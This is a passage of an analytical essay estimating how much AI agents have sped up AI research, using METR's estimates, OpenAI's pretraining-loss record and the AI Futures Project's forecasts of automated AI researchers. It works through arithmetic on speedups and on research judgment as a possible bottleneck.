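Some arithmetic shows how much AI must have contributed if METR's middle estimates are right. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's contribution would run at 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore multiplies the overall pace by

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

At 1.3 and 3, the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.1.

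Because training compute kept to its earlier trend, software progress must have sped up by more than the total. Suppose that software and compute each contributed half of the earlier progress. Software then has to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

Software is improving at 3 times the old rate. Without AI, it would be improving at 1.4 times the old rate, so AI has made software progress about 2.1 times faster (3 / 1.4).

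Agents are best at writing code, and Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output if a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. The company's progress also speeds up less than its researchers' output, because the supply of GPUs does not grow along with that output.

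The AI Futures Model's formula for experiment throughput accounts for this limit. The table counts eight times the code as eight times the coding labour and covers the developers' 90% range for the value of unlimited coding labour.

| Assumed effect of unlimited coding labour | Effect of eight times the coding labour |
|---|---|
| 2 times today's rate | 1.1 times |
| 20 times | 1.4 times |
| 201 times | 1.8 times |

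Even the most favourable row falls short of 2.1, and some of the growth in code probably came before October 2025. So if the model and METR's estimates are both roughly right, AI is helping with more than code, for example by analysing results or suggesting experiments. But every input is uncertain. Coding may matter more than the model assumes, or the test scores may overstate the progress.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

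Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models do this, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The test text is OpenAI's own code, with samples kept out of the training data. The measure, log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens. A lower L is better. The last column of the table converts L into the typical probability of the correct token, e^(−L), assuming natural logarithms.

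| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from this record that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Scaling laws, the usual formulas relating loss to compute, instead predict that as the loss approaches a floor, steady growth in compute will lower it by less each year.

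The factor of seven partly reflects a slow period before it. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and was far more capable. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through reasoning and later stages of training, which this measure does not capture. The record may also not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Zvi doubts it but notes that the sample of test text is small.

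OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though it reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. METR's 80% figure for Anthropic concerns a different company and measure, so both accounts can be right. But OpenAI's case is a reason not to attribute every acceleration to agents, because human researchers with enough compute can produce a steep one by themselves.

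Pachocki expects AI's role to grow. In mathematics, major results came in quick succession once OpenAI moved to a slightly better model. Deep learning has a long history of simple insights that people missed for years, so Pachocki considers a similar run of results in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027. Finding such insights would take the creative problem solving that the Princeton agents lacked, but in pretraining the loss shows whether an idea worked. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

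### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

Daniel Kokotajlo began 2026 with a median date of late 2029 for the Automated Coder, then moved it to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*. Other forecasters using similar methods were more cautious. METR's *Notes* include Thomas Kwa's simplified version of the model, which in February put 99% automation of AI research at about 2032.

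The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project added methods based on uplift (how much AI speeds up work) and on revenue. The forecast then depended less on time horizons, which had become very imprecise for the best models, and its dates moved only slightly earlier.

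None of these inputs measures research judgment. Time horizons come from tasks with a fixed goal, uplift can come from faster coding alone, and revenue reflects what customers will pay for. This is a minor problem for predicting the Automated Coder, which only has to replace programmers.

It is a bigger problem for the revision of 10 November, five days after METR's assessment. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts a more demanding milestone, an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. All of its forecasters now expect this in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down a great deal, whereas their earliest median date had been the end of 2028. They also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything by the end of 2027 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company,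 so the new dates should not count as separate confirmation of METR's findings.

The model's own numbers show what the new forecast requires of judgment. An AI with the judgment of a median researcher has to climb 3.1 standard deviations to match the best one. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as Redwood Research estimates, and each tenfold increase adds 1.35 standard deviations, AI gains about 1.6 a year. If judgment shares fully in the doubling that METR found, it gains 3.2. Counting from December 2026, the AI reaches the top at these dates:

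| AI's judgment today | Judgment improves at the old pace | Judgment improves twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | Late 2028 | End of 2027 |
| 1 standard deviation below | Mid-2029 | Early 2028 |
| 2 standard deviations below | Early 2030 | Mid-2028 |

Only one of the six cases gives 2027, and it assumes that a finding about well-specified tasks also applies to judgment. The table leaves out any further acceleration during the climb, which would make all these dates earlier.

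Another forecast for 2027 extrapolates from Anthropic's record of how much of its research Claude leads. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, concludes that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of that year. The record uses a scale from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. The 26% for August refers to AL4, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Research judgment matters most in the last step, to AL5, where nobody supplies the prompt, and the trend at AL4 is no evidence of how long that step will take.

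### If judgment is not the limit

Research at Anthropic seems to have sped up greatly in the same year that agents failed at open-ended projects. Naam would question whether the speedup extends beyond benchmarks, where success and failure are easier to define than in real work. But Naam's case rests mostly on data from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has released less detail.

Taken at face value, the combination suggests that AI companies may not need much better judgment to speed up their research. Two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. If agents can test such ideas at little expense, choosing them well matters less. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though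 many were not very original.

Zvi's reading of METR's assessment is close to this position. He sees no clear bottleneck ahead and thinks full recursive self-improvement is possible within a year if current trends continue. Boaz Barak of OpenAI describes the process as a short loop in which clever ideas lower a model's loss, which lets the model produce more such ideas. Kokotajlo takes a similar view.

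Results on the WeirdML V2 benchmark are some evidence against this view. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on WeirdML V2, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not targeted this kind of task with RL. Fast progress may therefore depend on cheap repeated attempts or targeted training, and neither is available in much of the most expensive AI research.

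If judgment is not what limits progress, progress could keep accelerating even if agents' judgment improves slowly, though companies would need human researchers for longer. Quick improvement would still help, because agents with better judgment get more out of the same experiments.

### If the failures are already out of date

The Princeton results are only a lower bound on what the summer's models can do. Since then, Anthropic has trained at least two better models that it has not released. Zvi quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their models with vastly more compute than outsiders can use. Neither fact shows that the models' judgment has improved.

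Abilities that seem absent can also appear quickly. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The agents tested on Earthborne Rangers in July learned nothing from practice, but their successors did learn from it by October.

But the timing suggests that this is not the full explanation. METR's comparison covers the whole year since October 2025, and for most of that year Anthropic's researchers worked with models no better than the ones that failed in the Princeton test. The acceleration therefore began without agents that could run open-ended projects. Anthropic's coding figure also predates the Princeton test, so success on loosely specified code did not carry over to research at that time. METR was still hearing in the autumn that AI mainly assists people.

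If judgment has nonetheless improved since the summer, the forecasts should start from a higher point. In the table above, starting one standard deviation higher today makes the date about four months earlier at the faster pace and about seven and a half months earlier at the slower one.

### If people are supplying the judgment

The evidence so far best fits a division of labour in which people choose the questions and recognise when an approach has failed, while agents do a growing share of the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, published before METR's assessment, implies that progress can continue this way until the human part holds back the rest. OpenAI's own data also support this division, and OpenAI concludes that people "remain a core part of the AI research loop".

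A doubling is entirely compatible with such a limit. Suppose that judgment makes up 20% of the work on software and stays at a human pace. To make the whole 2.1 times faster, agents need to speed up the other 80% only about threefold:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/2.9) ≈ 2.1.

If judgment makes up 20% of the work and agents later do the rest a hundred times faster, the whole runs 4.8 times faster, and no further gain in execution can push it past five. If judgment makes up 10%, the ceiling is ten. METR would not have noticed this limit in October, because it has little effect at a twofold speedup.

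Here the forecast depends mostly on how quickly agents acquire judgment. If they acquire it slowly, the acceleration of 2026 will continue for a while and then level off, and an extrapolation from METR's numbers will be far too steep. If agents also make the work of judgment ten times faster, the same formula gives an overall speedup of about 36.

Even if software progress levelled off at five times the old rate, software would improve as much in a year as it used to in five, and agents' judgment would improve too if it rises with effective compute. Kapoor and Narayanan's more gradual picture would hold only if judgment depended mainly on something that faster software progress does not provide, such as slow feedback from large training runs or experience that only people have.
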